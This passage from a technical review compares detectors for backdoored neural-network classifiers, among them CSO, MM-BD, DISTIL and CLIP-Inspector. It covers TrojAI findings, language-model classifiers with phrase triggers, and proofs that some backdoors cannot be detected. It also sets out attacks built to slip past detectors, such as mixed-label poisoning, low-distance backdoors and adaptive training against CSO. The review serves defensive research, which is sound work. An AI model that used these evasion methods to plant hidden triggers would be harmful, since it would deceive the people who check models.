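BTI-DBF and UMA both use clean images to set aside what the network learned normally. In the invented network whose "airplane" score was 10a + 12t − 2, UMA tries to set the coefficient of a to zero, then searches for anything that still raises the score. BTI-DBF keeps the coefficients unchanged, puts a in the mask with the clean features of every other class, and searches for a change to the image that changes t but not a.

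Masking can't damage the backdoor, since the weights never change, and one mask serves for all classes. UMA has to edit a fresh copy of the model for each class, and the backdoor may not survive the edit. But UMA produces a separate value for every class, which it can compare, while BTI-DBF produces one answer for the whole network.

A mask is also less precise than unlearning, because it can keep, drop or scale down a feature but can't separate the ways later layers use it. If a wing feature supports both "bird" and "airplane", unlearning can in principle cut its link to "airplane" and keep its link to "bird".

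Composite triggers could be a particular problem for BTI-DBF, because they consist of ordinary features and BTI-DBF's search penalises any change to those features. UMA removes only the features of the class it is testing, so a trigger made from other classes' features might survive. This is a guess based on the loss functions. Neither paper tests the other's method, and the BTI-DBF tests don't include composite triggers.

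### Looking for a common shift

Li and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, dropped the masks altogether. Their detector, CEPA, allows a different change δₓ for every image x, and requires only that all the changes have the same effect on some internal layer. With f(x) as the activations of that layer and p as the network's probability for class k, it minimises the average of

−log p(x + δₓ) + λ·‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖².

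The first term pushes each image into class k. The second pulls every image's shift in activations towards a common shift μ, the average of the individual shifts. CEPA starts with no change and stops soon after 90% of the images reach k, which keeps the changes small without a separate penalty.

Adversarial perturbations can also push each image into k, but there is no reason to expect them to shift the activations in the same way. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and three images shift by (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0). Their average shift is (4, 0), and the typical distance from it is 0.8, or 0.2 times the average's length. Three unrelated shifts, such as (4, 1), (−1, 4) and (0, −2), have an average of (1, 1) and a typical distance of 3.3, or 2.3 times the average's length. CEPA looks for a class where this ratio is unusually low or the common shift is unusually long, using the same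 anomaly index as Neural Cleanse.

The evidence so far is thin. Li and colleagues tested only four backdoored networks and one clean one on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1.8% of the training images for the patch, blended and chessboard triggers, and altered about 16% for the warping trigger. In the fifth layer, the index for the length of the shift was between 7.1 and 27.5 for the backdoored networks and 0.5 for the clean one. In the 13th layer, the index for the chessboard trigger was 0.23, too low to reveal the backdoor.

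Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and reporting a backdoor if any index is 2 or more. That rule would have flagged their own clean network, whose index for the ratio in the 13th layer was 2.02. Checking more layers makes a clean network more likely to reach the threshold in at least one of them, so the threshold would need to be higher.

CEPA is also slow. It took about two hours on the CIFAR-10 network, which had taken 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours on a CIFAR-100 network.

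### DISTIL: a search restricted to plausible pictures

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) returns to searching for an image, but restricts the search with a ready-made diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each of 50 steps, DISTIL adjusts the picture to raise the suspect classifier's probability for a target class and lower its probability for a source class. If the classifier gives the finished picture a probability of at least 95% for the target, the picture becomes the candidate trigger.

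Two things are meant to keep out adversarial perturbations. The diffusion model has learned to produce realistic pictures, so it rarely ends at the fine noise that fools classifiers. DISTIL also adds random noise at every step, which should disrupt patterns that depend on exact pixel values. It then adds the candidate δ to images of the source class and computes the average of

p_target(x + δ) − p_source(x + δ).

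The network's score is the highest such average over all pairs of classes. A planted trigger should transfer strongly to new images, more so than a shortcut in a clean network.

The search needs no clean images, so the paper calls the method data-free. But the scoring needs some, because δ must be applied to images of the source class.

A more basic difficulty is that a diffusion model guided by a classifier towards "airplane" may well draw an airplane. Restricting the search to realistic pictures removes false triggers that look like noise, but it doesn't remove class features and might even favour them. Mirzaei and colleagues accept that clean networks have natural shortcuts and rely on these being weaker than planted ones.

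DISTIL was tested on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, with 100 clean networks added. Its accuracy averaged 88.5% over 11 attacks and three datasets. Averaging the DISTIL paper's results for the other detectors in the same way gives 81% for BTI-DBF, 70% for UNICORN and 59% for Neural Cleanse. On six rounds of the TrojAI programme, DISTIL averaged 81% and K-Arm 80%. K-Arm was better in three rounds, all early, and much worse in the last (62% against 80%).

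The diffusion model accounts for most of DISTIL's performance. With clean images available in both cases, accuracy on the TrojAI rounds averaged 84% with the diffusion model and 66% when the search worked directly on pixels. Adding noise raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.1 points, depending on the round, when Mirzaei and colleagues used fixed settings instead of choosing them on TrojAI's training networks, so DISTIL's best figures depend partly on labelled examples.

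### CLIP-Inspector: a backdoor outside the image features

Most feature-space detectors assume that the trigger changes the image's features. *CLIP-Inspector* (April 2026) addresses a backdoor whose trigger barely changes them. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The paper studies a form of prompt tuning in which a provider adapts CLIP to a new task by training only a small extra network, which adjusts the texts to suit each image. An attacker can plant a backdoor in this network, so that the trigger makes it shift the texts and the target class becomes the closest match.

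CLIP-Inspector avoids the question of where the backdoor sits by searching the image again, under a strict limit. For each class c, it looks for one perturbation δ that changes no colour value by more than 4 out of 255 and makes

score of c − highest score of any other class

as large as possible, averaged over 1,000 unlabelled pictures that don't belong to any of the classes. The search stops after about 32 steps.

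Limits on strength and time separate a trigger from an adversarial perturbation. CLIP-Inspector fixes the size of the pattern and measures how well it works, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works and then measures its size. In one set of tests, the recovered perturbation succeeded on 91% of images for the planted target and on less than 5% for other classes. Using unrelated images also helps, because the planted backdoor works on almost any image. The detector combines the success rate and the loss into one score per class, and flags the network if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean.

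The paper tests 50 networks, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. Three of the four attacks, including blended and warping triggers, used a poisoning rate of 10%, and the fourth optimised an almost invisible trigger together with the network. CLIP-Inspector had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor (another inversion method) and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse did no better than chance, as expected when most of the triggers are faint changes to the whole image.

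At its fixed threshold, CLIP-Inspector missed two of the 40 backdoored networks and flagged one of the ten clean ones. With so few clean networks, the actual false positive rate could easily be several times higher or lower than 10%. The threshold also has the same weakness as Neural Cleanse's, since with 50 classes and independent, normally distributed scores, about two thirds of clean networks would have at least one class above it. The CLIP-Inspector paper recommends calibrating the threshold on known networks where possible.

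The tests also made the task easier because CLIP-Inspector searched at most 50 classes per network, and the true target was always among them. Scanning 50 classes took under an hour, so a defender who had a 1,000-class network and didn't know the target would need most of a day.

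## Suppressing class features during the search

UMA keeps airplane features out of a trigger search by unlearning the airplane class in a copy of the network. This can damage the backdoor, and the defender has to repeat it for every class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) instead leaves the weights unchanged and adds a penalty to the search. The penalty grows when a candidate trigger produces internal features like those of the class under test. This method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), is an extra term for existing detectors.

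A backdoor's target class can reach a high score through its own features or through the trigger, while every other class has only its own features. If the search can't use class features, the target should be the only class that still scores well.

### The linear case

Yang and colleagues first show this for a linear classifier. It gives class k the score wₖ·y, where y is a vector of image features (with a constant 1 added) and wₖ is the vector of weights for that class. Suppose a detector looks for the highest score each class can reach when y has length 1. That maximum is the length of wₖ, and the detector reports a backdoor if one class's maximum stands out from the others.

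Next, they assume that training builds each class's weights by adding up multiples of that class's own training examples yᵢ. The target class t also includes a multiple of a poisoned example b:

wₖ = Σ γᵢyᵢ for any other class, and wₜ = Σ γᵢyᵢ + αb for the target,

where α is positive and no γᵢ is negative.

Now suppose the search can only use a y that is perpendicular to every clean example yᵢ of the class, so that y·yᵢ = 0. For a non-target class, every term of wₖ·y is then zero, so the best score is zero. For the target class, the clean terms are also zero, but the part of αb that is perpendicular to the clean examples remains. The best score is the length of that part, which is positive unless b is a linear combination of the clean examples.

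In an invented example with three features (truck, airplane and trigger), the weights are (5, 0, 0) for "truck" and (0, 3, 2) for "airplane", the backdoor's target. Without the restriction, the best scores are 5 for "truck" and about 3.6 for "airplane", so the detector would suspect the wrong class. With the restriction, the scores are 0 and 2, so it would correctly suspect "airplane".

### Where the assumptions fail

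The exact zero depends on each class's weights containing only that class's own examples. Yang and colleagues write that this holds for multi-class versions of the perceptron and the support vector machine, two standard linear methods. But the usual versions of both also subtract examples of other classes that the model tends to confuse with class k. A pattern can then score above zero for a non-target class just by looking unlike those other classes.

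The poisoned example also has to lie outside the space that the clean examples span. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the 5,000 training images in each class will normally span every possible direction. No pattern is perpendicular to all of them, so the strict rule would exclude every pattern, including the trigger, if it were applied to raw pixels. Using only a few clean images avoids this, but they cover only some of the class's features.

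A positive score doesn't prove there is a trigger, either. The poisoned example b might be a cat with a trigger on it, so cat features also remain after the restriction. A few cats mislabelled as airplanes would have a similar effect.

The linear derivation is a reason to try CSO, but it can't guarantee that CSO works on a real network, because deep networks aren't linear in the pixels and their classes share features. Dogs, cats and horses all have eyes and legs, for example. In the 17th layer of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the average similarity between images of the target class and images of other classes was 0.24 to 0.39, compared with 0.50 to 0.77 within the target class.

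### A mask for each class and a penalty

The practical version replaces the strict rule with a penalty on similarity. It splits the network after the last convolutional layer into A, which computes the features, and B, which turns them into class scores. For each class k, it learns a mask v over the features by minimising

Σ [ℓ(k, B(v·A(x))) − ℓ(k, B((1 − v)·A(x)))]

over a few clean images x of that class. This is BTI-DBF's mask loss, except that every class gets its own mask. The penalty for a candidate image z is then the average, over the same clean images, of

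max(0, cos(A(z), v·A(x))).

The cosine between two lists of features is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions. If the cosines with three clean images are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the penalty counts the negative cosine as 0 and equals (0.5 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or about 0.27.

Setting negative cosines to zero prevents the search from reducing its loss by moving away from the class's features without getting closer to a backdoor. In a test on source-specific patch backdoors, detection fell from 96% to 70% without this step, and to 88% with one mask for all classes.

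Nothing keeps the mask small, which caused problems for BTI-DBF but probably matters less here. If the mask keeps everything, the penalty compares the candidate with all the features of the class's images, but the search still has something to change.

In the invented network whose "airplane" score was 10a + 12t − 2, CSO penalizes the search for using the airplane features a. It doesn't change either coefficient, so it can't damage the backdoor. However, the search can still use airplane features if they raise the score by more than they add to the penalty.

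The penalty also counts some similarity that the candidate trigger didn't cause. Neural Cleanse, for example, adds a pattern to pictures of other classes, and a picture of a cat already shares features with pictures of dogs. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends CSO to language models used as classifiers, and instead compares the shift that a candidate trigger causes with the direction from the original example to examples of the target class.

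In one test, the classifier judged whether film reviews were positive, and the trigger was a short phrase. When Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 candidate tokens by their effect on the output, "Effective" came first and a word from the real trigger came 830th. With the new penalty, the trigger word rose to second and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. The penalty might also help image detectors that start from real pictures, but these tests were only on language models.

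### PT-RED and MM-BD

Yang and colleagues added the penalty to Neural Cleanse and to two detectors that work quite differently, PT-RED and MM-BD.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) introduces PT-RED. The method looks for faint triggers that an attacker adds to the original pixel values, whether in a single pixel or across the whole image, so it searches for a pattern v that changes the network's output when added to an image. For every pair of a source class and a target class, it starts with v = 0 and adjusts v until the network assigns most source images (80%, for example) to the target class. If v is unusually small for some pair, the network may have a backdoor.

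The score for a pair is 1 divided by the size of v. A ten-class network has 90 pairs, and a backdoor with one target can affect at most nine of them. PT-RED therefore fits a Gamma distribution G to the 81 lowest scores and computes

p = 1 − G(highest score)⁹⁰.

This is the probability that the highest of 90 ordinary scores would be at least as high as the one observed. Unlike Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, it accounts for the number of comparisons. PT-RED reports a backdoor if p is below a threshold such as 0.05. It also corrects for pairs that the network already confuses, since a small v is enough to move most cats to "dog" if the network already classifies many cats as dogs.

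*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), which the runner-up in the Rayan contest adapted, detects backdoors without trying to reconstruct a trigger. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise a class's margin, which is the class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It does this 30 times for each class and keeps the largest margin for each. It then uses a Gamma distribution, much as PT-RED does, to decide whether the class with the largest margin overall is an outlier.

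The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while objects within a class vary. Birds, for example, come in many shapes and poses. Wang and colleagues argue that the network therefore overfits to the trigger, which gives the target class an unusually large margin. For a linear network, they also derive a lower limit on the trigger's effect. If the network classifies every training image, including the poisoned ones, with a margin of at least τ, then adding the trigger to a cat image must turn a lead of at least τ for "cat" into a lead of at least τ for the target class. The trigger alone must change the difference between the two class scores by at least 2τ.

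A clean class can still have a larger margin if its natural features are very uniform. Wang and colleagues call such a shortcut an "intrinsic" backdoor and say that ruling it out in general is an open problem. CSO should reduce false alarms of this kind.

The original MM-BD needs no clean images, but the version with CSO needs some from each class, so part of any improvement may come from this extra information. Ten images per class were enough in most tests, and five did nearly as well. With only one, MM-BD with CSO correctly judged 70% of clean networks, down from 96%.

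### Tests at the lowest workable poisoning rates

The tests used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the first 40 classes of TinyImageNet. For each setting, Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks, using the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an attack success rate of about 90%. They also trained ten clean networks per dataset and ran every detector five times on each network. A run on a backdoored network counted as a success only if the detector reported a backdoor and identified the right target class.

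These are the percentages of correct runs for all-to-one backdoors on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse, alone → with CSO | PT-RED, alone → with CSO | MM-BD, alone → with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean networks) | 0% | 72 → 70 | 62 → 72 | 86 → 96 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.1% | 90 → 100 | 0 → 54 | 82 → 92 |
| Blended patch | 5% | 82 → 100 | 90 → 100 | 98 → 100 |
| Warping | 5% | 26 → 54 | 46 → 62 | 90 → 88 |
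| Input-specific | 5% | 44 → 74 | 4 → 12 | 76 → 84 |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 0 → 4 | 10 → 10 | 30 → 76 |
| Fewer colour levels | 1% | 0 → 18 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 36 |

In a label-consistent attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels. All six versions also detected every backdoor with a one-pixel trigger or a faint chessboard pattern.

CSO helps in most rows and never does much harm. The large gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small ones are weak evidence that it helps. Each percentage comes from 50 runs on only ten networks, so a single network can change it by ten points.

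MM-BD with CSO is the best of these detectors overall, and the only one with few false alarms. Even with CSO, Neural Cleanse flagged 30% of the clean networks. For PT-RED, a threshold of 0.05 should give a 5% false positive rate, but the actual rate was 38% without CSO and 28% with it, so the Gamma distribution evidently doesn't describe clean networks very well.

The results on the other two datasets are more mixed. For MM-BD, CSO raised the share of correct runs on clean networks from 76% to 86% on GTSRB and from 78% to 88% on TinyImageNet. On GTSRB, it also raised detection of patch triggers from 52% to 78%. But detection remained low for input-specific triggers, at 36% on GTSRB and 28% on TinyImageNet, and for the chessboard pattern, at 48% on both.

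On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse identified the correct target for every patch backdoor, with or without CSO. However, it also flagged 90% of the clean networks without CSO and 72% with it, so a positive result would be very weak evidence of a backdoor.

These figures are accuracies at fixed thresholds, not AUCs. A run counts as a failure if the detector flags a backdoored network but names the wrong class, a mistake that wouldn't affect an AUC. UMA wasn't among the methods tested, so its AUC of 91 can't be compared with these percentages. The closest comparison is for reflection triggers on CIFAR-10, where MM-BD succeeded in 76% of runs on its own and 94% with CSO, while UMA detected 74% of the backdoored networks. The networks were different, so these results don't show which method is better.

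### How similar the trigger is to the target class

CSO should work worst when triggered images have the same internal features as the target class. Yang and colleagues measured this similarity in the 17th layer on CIFAR-10. Their measurements also show how much the trigger changes it:

| Trigger | Other classes, no trigger | Other classes, with trigger | Within the target class | Detected by MM-BD with CSO |
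|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 92% |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Warping | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Label-consistent | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 76% |
| Input-specific | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 36% |

The first four triggers don't make images more similar to the target class, even though the network now assigns them to it. This strongly supports CSO's main assumption. The last two make images much more similar to the target class, and one of them, reducing the number of colour levels, is also the hardest trigger to detect. But similarity can't fully explain how hard a trigger is to detect, because MM-BD with CSO detects input-specific triggers better than label-consistent ones.

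### What low poisoning rates do to published results

The poisoning rate is also part of the explanation. When Yang and colleagues raised it to 10%, MM-BD's detection of label-consistent backdoors rose from 30% to 78% without CSO and from 76% to 100% with it. Detection of the colour-level trigger rose from 0% to 66% without CSO and from 36% to 88% with it. So CSO helps most when the backdoor leaves a weak trace, and a detector that does well at a 10% poisoning rate may do much worse at lower rates.

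Some earlier detectors performed much worse than in their published results. BTI-DBF had identified the correct target for every BadNets network at a poisoning rate of 5%, but did so for only 72% at 0.1%, which is 50 altered images in the CIFAR-10 training set. UNICORN fell from 95% to 54%. Neural Cleanse, which is much older and simpler, still reached 90%.

Yang and colleagues attribute these drops to the low poisoning rates, but low rates can't fully explain UNICORN's drop. *UNICORN* reports one false alarm on 20 clean networks, an accuracy of 95%. In the CSO tests, the method was right in only 52% of runs on clean networks, which were trained without poisoned data. Both tests used the same architecture and dataset, and both reported a backdoor when a recovered trigger worked on more than 90% of images. Differences in how the networks were made, or in how well the search converged, must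 account for some of the gap. BAN's designers also found that UNICORN flagged a third of clean networks.

BTI-DBF has a different problem because it always reports a target class and cannot report that a network is clean. Yang and colleagues added a rule based on how often the altered images end up in the same class. With a lenient threshold, the method flagged every clean CIFAR-10 network. With the strictest threshold, it correctly identified clean networks in 40% of runs, but its detection rate for BadNets fell to 12%.

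Missing a backdoor at a very low poisoning rate isn't always a serious failure, since the backdoor may hardly work. Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on label-consistent attacks at four poisoning rates. It detected the backdoor in one of ten networks at the lowest rate and in all ten at the highest, but the attack success rate also rose, from 11% to 94%. The CSO tests are more worrying because nearly all their backdoors worked well.

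### Mixed-label and other source-specific backdoors

Yang and colleagues also introduced a mixed-label attack, which combines mislabelled and correctly labelled poisoned images to make a source-specific backdoor more selective. In an ordinary source-specific BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger also worked on 54% of images from classes the attacker hadn't chosen. The mixed-label version reduced this to 25%.

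It also made the backdoor harder to detect. These are the percentages of successful runs on CIFAR-10 with one source class:

| Trigger | MM-BD, ordinary → mixed-label | MM-BD with CSO, ordinary → mixed-label |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 66 → 40 | 96 → 70 |
| Chessboard | 32 → 0 | 78 → 66 |
| One pixel | 68 → 20 | 100 → 94 |
| Blended patch | 52 → 12 | 84 → 78 |

The correctly labelled images probably limit the margin that the trigger can produce on its own. CSO makes up for much of the loss, but not in every setting. A more selective version of the patch attack reduced detection from 70% to 46%. On two other architectures, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, MM-BD detected none of the mixed-label patch backdoors without CSO, and only 36% and 20%, respectively, with it.

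Some source-specific backdoors are hard to detect even without mixed labels. MM-BD with CSO succeeded in 20% of runs on warping triggers with one source class, compared with 88% when the trigger worked on all classes. For the colour-level trigger, it succeeded in 36% of runs in both cases.

### Attackers who imitate the target class

The attack that blended pieces of a dog's face into images should be difficult for CSO, because its penalty discourages the features that the trigger contains. MM-BD with CSO still found the target in every run on the fainter versions of the attack and in 90% of runs on the strongest.

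One possible reason is that the features of triggered images still differed substantially from those of real dogs. Even in the strongest version, their cosine similarity was 0.64, which means the part of one feature vector perpendicular to the other has 77% of that vector's length. The network may have learned features of the blended pieces, such as their sharp edges, that real dogs don't have.

CSO did much worse against attackers who control the training and hide the difference between triggered and clean images inside the network. In one such attack, the attacker trains a second network to tell the two apart by their internal features, and trains the classifier to prevent this. MM-BD alone found none of these backdoors, but with CSO it found 40%. Against another attack, which plants the backdoor in a pre-trained feature extractor and disguises the poisoned features, CSO raised detection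 from 4% to 60%.

Neither of those attacks was designed with CSO in mind. The dog-face attack was, but it only altered training images. An attacker who included CSO's penalty in training might reduce detection to below 40%.

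## What these detectors cannot establish

Researchers score a detector on networks they already know to be clean or backdoored. A defender cannot tell from these scores alone how likely a flagged network is to have a backdoor. That likelihood depends partly on how common backdoors are among the networks the defender checks, which no benchmark measures.

### When backdoors are rare

Suppose a model library holds 10,000 networks and 1% of them have backdoors. (The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure.) With UMA's average error rates on CIFAR-10, 6.4% false positives and 14.8% false negatives, the results would be:

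| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 634 | 9,266 | 9,900 |
| Total | 719 | 9,281 | 10,000 |

Only about 12% of the flagged networks have backdoors. UMA's error rates on the TDC's CIFAR-10 networks would give 4%, and its rates on Zhao and colleagues' own traffic-sign networks would give 26%. HTell has much lower error rates, but would still reach only 32%. In a typical benchmark, where half the networks are backdoored, 93% of UMA's flags would be correct.

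For half of its flags to be correct in this library, UMA would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% without missing any more backdoors. A detector would have to check about 350 clean networks without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.9%.

AUC hides this problem because it compares one backdoored network with one clean network, however rare backdoors are. It also gives equal weight to all false positive rates, although only very low ones are useful when backdoors are rare. Two invented detectors show the difference:

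- **Detector A** scores 80% of backdoored networks above every clean one, and scatters the other 20% randomly among the clean networks.
- **Detector B** scores every backdoored network above 80% of the clean ones, but mixes them randomly with the remaining 20%.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.9. In the library, A can catch 80 backdoored networks with no false alarms. To catch the same number, B also has to flag about 1,584 clean networks, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct.

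Running a second detector on the flagged networks could rule out some false positives. If it had the same error rates as UMA and its mistakes were unrelated to UMA's, 64% of the networks that both detectors flagged would have backdoors. But two detectors that look for similar shortcuts will probably flag some of the same clean networks by mistake.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues describe how analysts in the TrojAI programme looked for clean networks that many detectors misjudged. In each of the first 12 rounds, the analysts took each team's best detector and counted how many of these detectors misjudged each clean network. If at least half did, the analysts treated the network as a candidate for a natural vulnerability, a shortcut that works like a trigger although nobody planted it. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean networks were candidates. Across the five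 image-classification rounds, 27 of 518 were candidates, or about 5%.

Some of these candidates could be coincidences. If four teams each flagged 10% of the clean networks independently, at least two teams would agree on about 5% of those networks. The analysts therefore compared the candidates' training settings with those of randomly chosen clean networks. In some rounds, but not all, the candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training, which hardens a network against small malicious changes to its input. The analysts didn't establish a cause for this difference.

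They also searched for natural triggers directly, using the street-sign classifiers from the 2022 image round. For each network, they optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, to cause a consistent misclassification. Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored networks. Small patches on the sign, which most resemble the planted patch triggers, had success rates above 80% only on backdoored networks.

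Many of those patches had rediscovered the planted backdoor. When the patch started from a class that the attacker had also used, 73% of the high-scoring patches led to the attacker's target class. Once the analysts removed the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the success rates for clean and backdoored networks looked similar. No remaining small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The report's concluding sentence has the exclusion the wrong way round, but its other results only make sense this way.)

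Reese and colleagues warn in their executive summary that attackers could exploit natural vulnerabilities just like planted triggers, which makes the distinction between a flawed network and an attacked one less clear. But in the chapter on the patch experiments, they call planted triggers "effectively a different class of attack" and conclude that natural vulnerabilities didn't distort the programme's scores. They add that the success rates of natural vulnerabilities can still be worrying.

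The case for calling the detection of a natural shortcut a false alarm is strongest when the question is whether someone tampered with the network, since a buyer who accuses a supplier on that basis is wrong. The patch results suggest that success rates could help to distinguish natural shortcuts from planted triggers, but a detector has to work with the trigger it recovers, which may be much weaker than the planted one. In TrojAI's object-detection rounds, natural patches could succeed more than 50% of the time, while one of the best inversion methods often recovered versions of planted triggers that worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

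A natural shortcut can make a network unsafe to use even if no attacker touched its training, because people can exploit the shortcut on purpose. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could build a pitch on a military base so that the classifier labels the base a school.

The analysts also tried to measure such weaknesses, using a satellite-image classifier with 67% accuracy. They kept the true class fixed and tested whether the error rate changed with the hour, month, cloud cover or location. For military facilities, the error rate was significantly different in images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. They tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but the difference was more than 14 standard errors, so searching many windows is unlikely to explain it alone. The hour may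 not be the cause, because the method assumes the hour is independent of location and other attributes. They hadn't yet tested whether networks with more of these weaknesses cause more false alarms.

So a detector that finds a working shortcut has found something worth investigating. It hasn't established who put it there.

### Backdoors that resemble the normal task

In work included in Reese and colleagues' TrojAI report, researchers at Indiana University measured the distance between a backdoored network's normal task and its combined task, which covers both normal and triggered behaviour. They describe each task as a probability distribution over image-label pairs. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

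In the simplest case, triggered images never occur naturally. The distance is then

d = βp / (1 + βp),

where p is the share of ordinary images on which the backdoor works once someone adds the trigger, and β measures how often triggered images appear in the attacker's version of the task. For example, take ten equally common classes and β = 0.1. An all-to-one backdoor works on nine tenths of the images, so its distance is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083. A backdoor with one source class works on a tenth of them, and its distance is about 0.010. This fits the earlier results in which source-specific backdoors and low poisoning rates made detection harder.

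Detection should get harder as the distance shrinks because the two jobs then differ on fewer images, or differ less on each one. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, tested this with an attack that keeps the distance small. They used four datasets, with 200 clean and 200 backdoored networks in each comparison, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. All the backdoors were source-specific. These are the ranges over the four datasets for three familiar detectors:

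| Detector | Accuracy on BadNets | Accuracy on the low-distance attack |
|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 96–100% | 57–65% |
| MNTD | 98–100% | 51–55% |
| ABS | 95–100% | 49–52% |

With 400 networks per test, a result near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. ABS was therefore no better than chance, and MNTD was at best slightly better. K-Arm kept some ability to detect these backdoors. Of the six detectors tested, only SCAn did about as well, at 59% to 63%. It has the advantage of using images that include some triggered ones.

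These results don't show that a small distance defeats every possible detector. For detectors that compare outputs, Tang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average difference between the two networks' scores for the target class on triggered images, and this limit shrinks with the distance. For detectors that read weights, they derived only a lower limit on how much the weights differ, so the weights can still differ substantially when the distance is small. New detectors also caught the backdoors that evaded MNTD and ABS in the TDC's final round.

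### Semantic backdoors

The triggers of a semantic backdoor are natural but unusual images with no added pattern, such as green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic backdoor as a set of images from outside the normal task that the attacker adds to the training set under the target label.

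This leaves trigger inversion with very little to find. Two photographs of green cars may have no pixels in common, and there may be no small patch that makes the network treat a picture of a cat as a green car. The composite trigger is the closest case in UMA's tests, and it was also the hardest for UMA to detect.

Berta and colleagues designed a detector for an unusual situation, in which a consumer-protection authority secretly tests a company that trains networks for customers. The authority orders a network, so it knows the clean training set and the full training recipe. It can't just train its own copy and compare the weights, because details such as the order of parallel calculations make training hard to reproduce exactly.

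To check a company's network for backdoors, an authority trains fewer than 30 reference networks, some clean and some with semantic backdoors. It then measures how differently the company's network and each clean reference network behave on a set of test images, and uses the median difference as the score. In the most reliable version, the authority asks the company to use adversarial training and generates test images that are as far as possible from the clean ones. This version could often separate clean and backdoored networks completely.

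This result is promising for an authority, but it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished network without its training set or recipe. The detector's threshold also suits a balanced test better than a real library. It maximises the share of backdoored networks caught minus the false positive rate, so a percentage point of each counts equally. In the library of 10,000 networks, catching one more backdoored network therefore counts as much as wrongly flagging 99 more clean ones.

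### What cryptography rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some networks no practical detector can succeed, even one better than those that failed above. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its run time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

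"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for every training procedure, there are backdoors that a defender can't detect if they can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The proof assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the weights.

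Their results for defenders who can see the weights are much narrower. They cover two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random features:

- **Cosine units (random Fourier features).** The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.
- **ReLU units.** The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of finding a faint signal that involves only a few of the variables in noisy data.

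A detector can have the weights and the training data and still fail. The result also limits the detector's AUC. Suppose an efficient detector had an AUC of 0.6 on these networks. Given a network of unknown status, a defender could train a clean one by the same procedure, score both, and guess "backdoored" if the unknown network scored higher. They would guess "backdoored" for 60% of backdoored networks and 50% of clean ones, and this noticeable difference would contradict the theorem. Every efficient detector must therefore have an AUC of almost exactly 0.5 on these networks, even if it has learned from thousands of labelled examples.

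In the cosine networks, the attacker's trigger is one fixed change that works on any input, which is what trigger inversion looks for. The theorem implies that no efficient search can find such a change in the backdoored networks noticeably more often than in the clean ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectability result does not show that ordinary poisoned image classifiers are undetectable. It applies to networks that keep random features, whereas normal training adjusts every layer, and they describe it as a proof of concept. Their attacker also tampers with the random numbers used in training and leaves the data alone. They write that data poisoning is probably detectable, because existing defences can find traces of it. Detectors with AUCs above 0.9 on poisoned networks support this. They also call detecting backdoors in classifiers "impossible", which is a stronger claim than their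 theorems support when the defender has the weights.

The theorems rule out an efficient detector that can guarantee that an arbitrary network has no backdoor. A negative result from UMA means only that one kind of search found no suspicious pattern. Any stronger conclusion requires assumptions about how the attacker worked.

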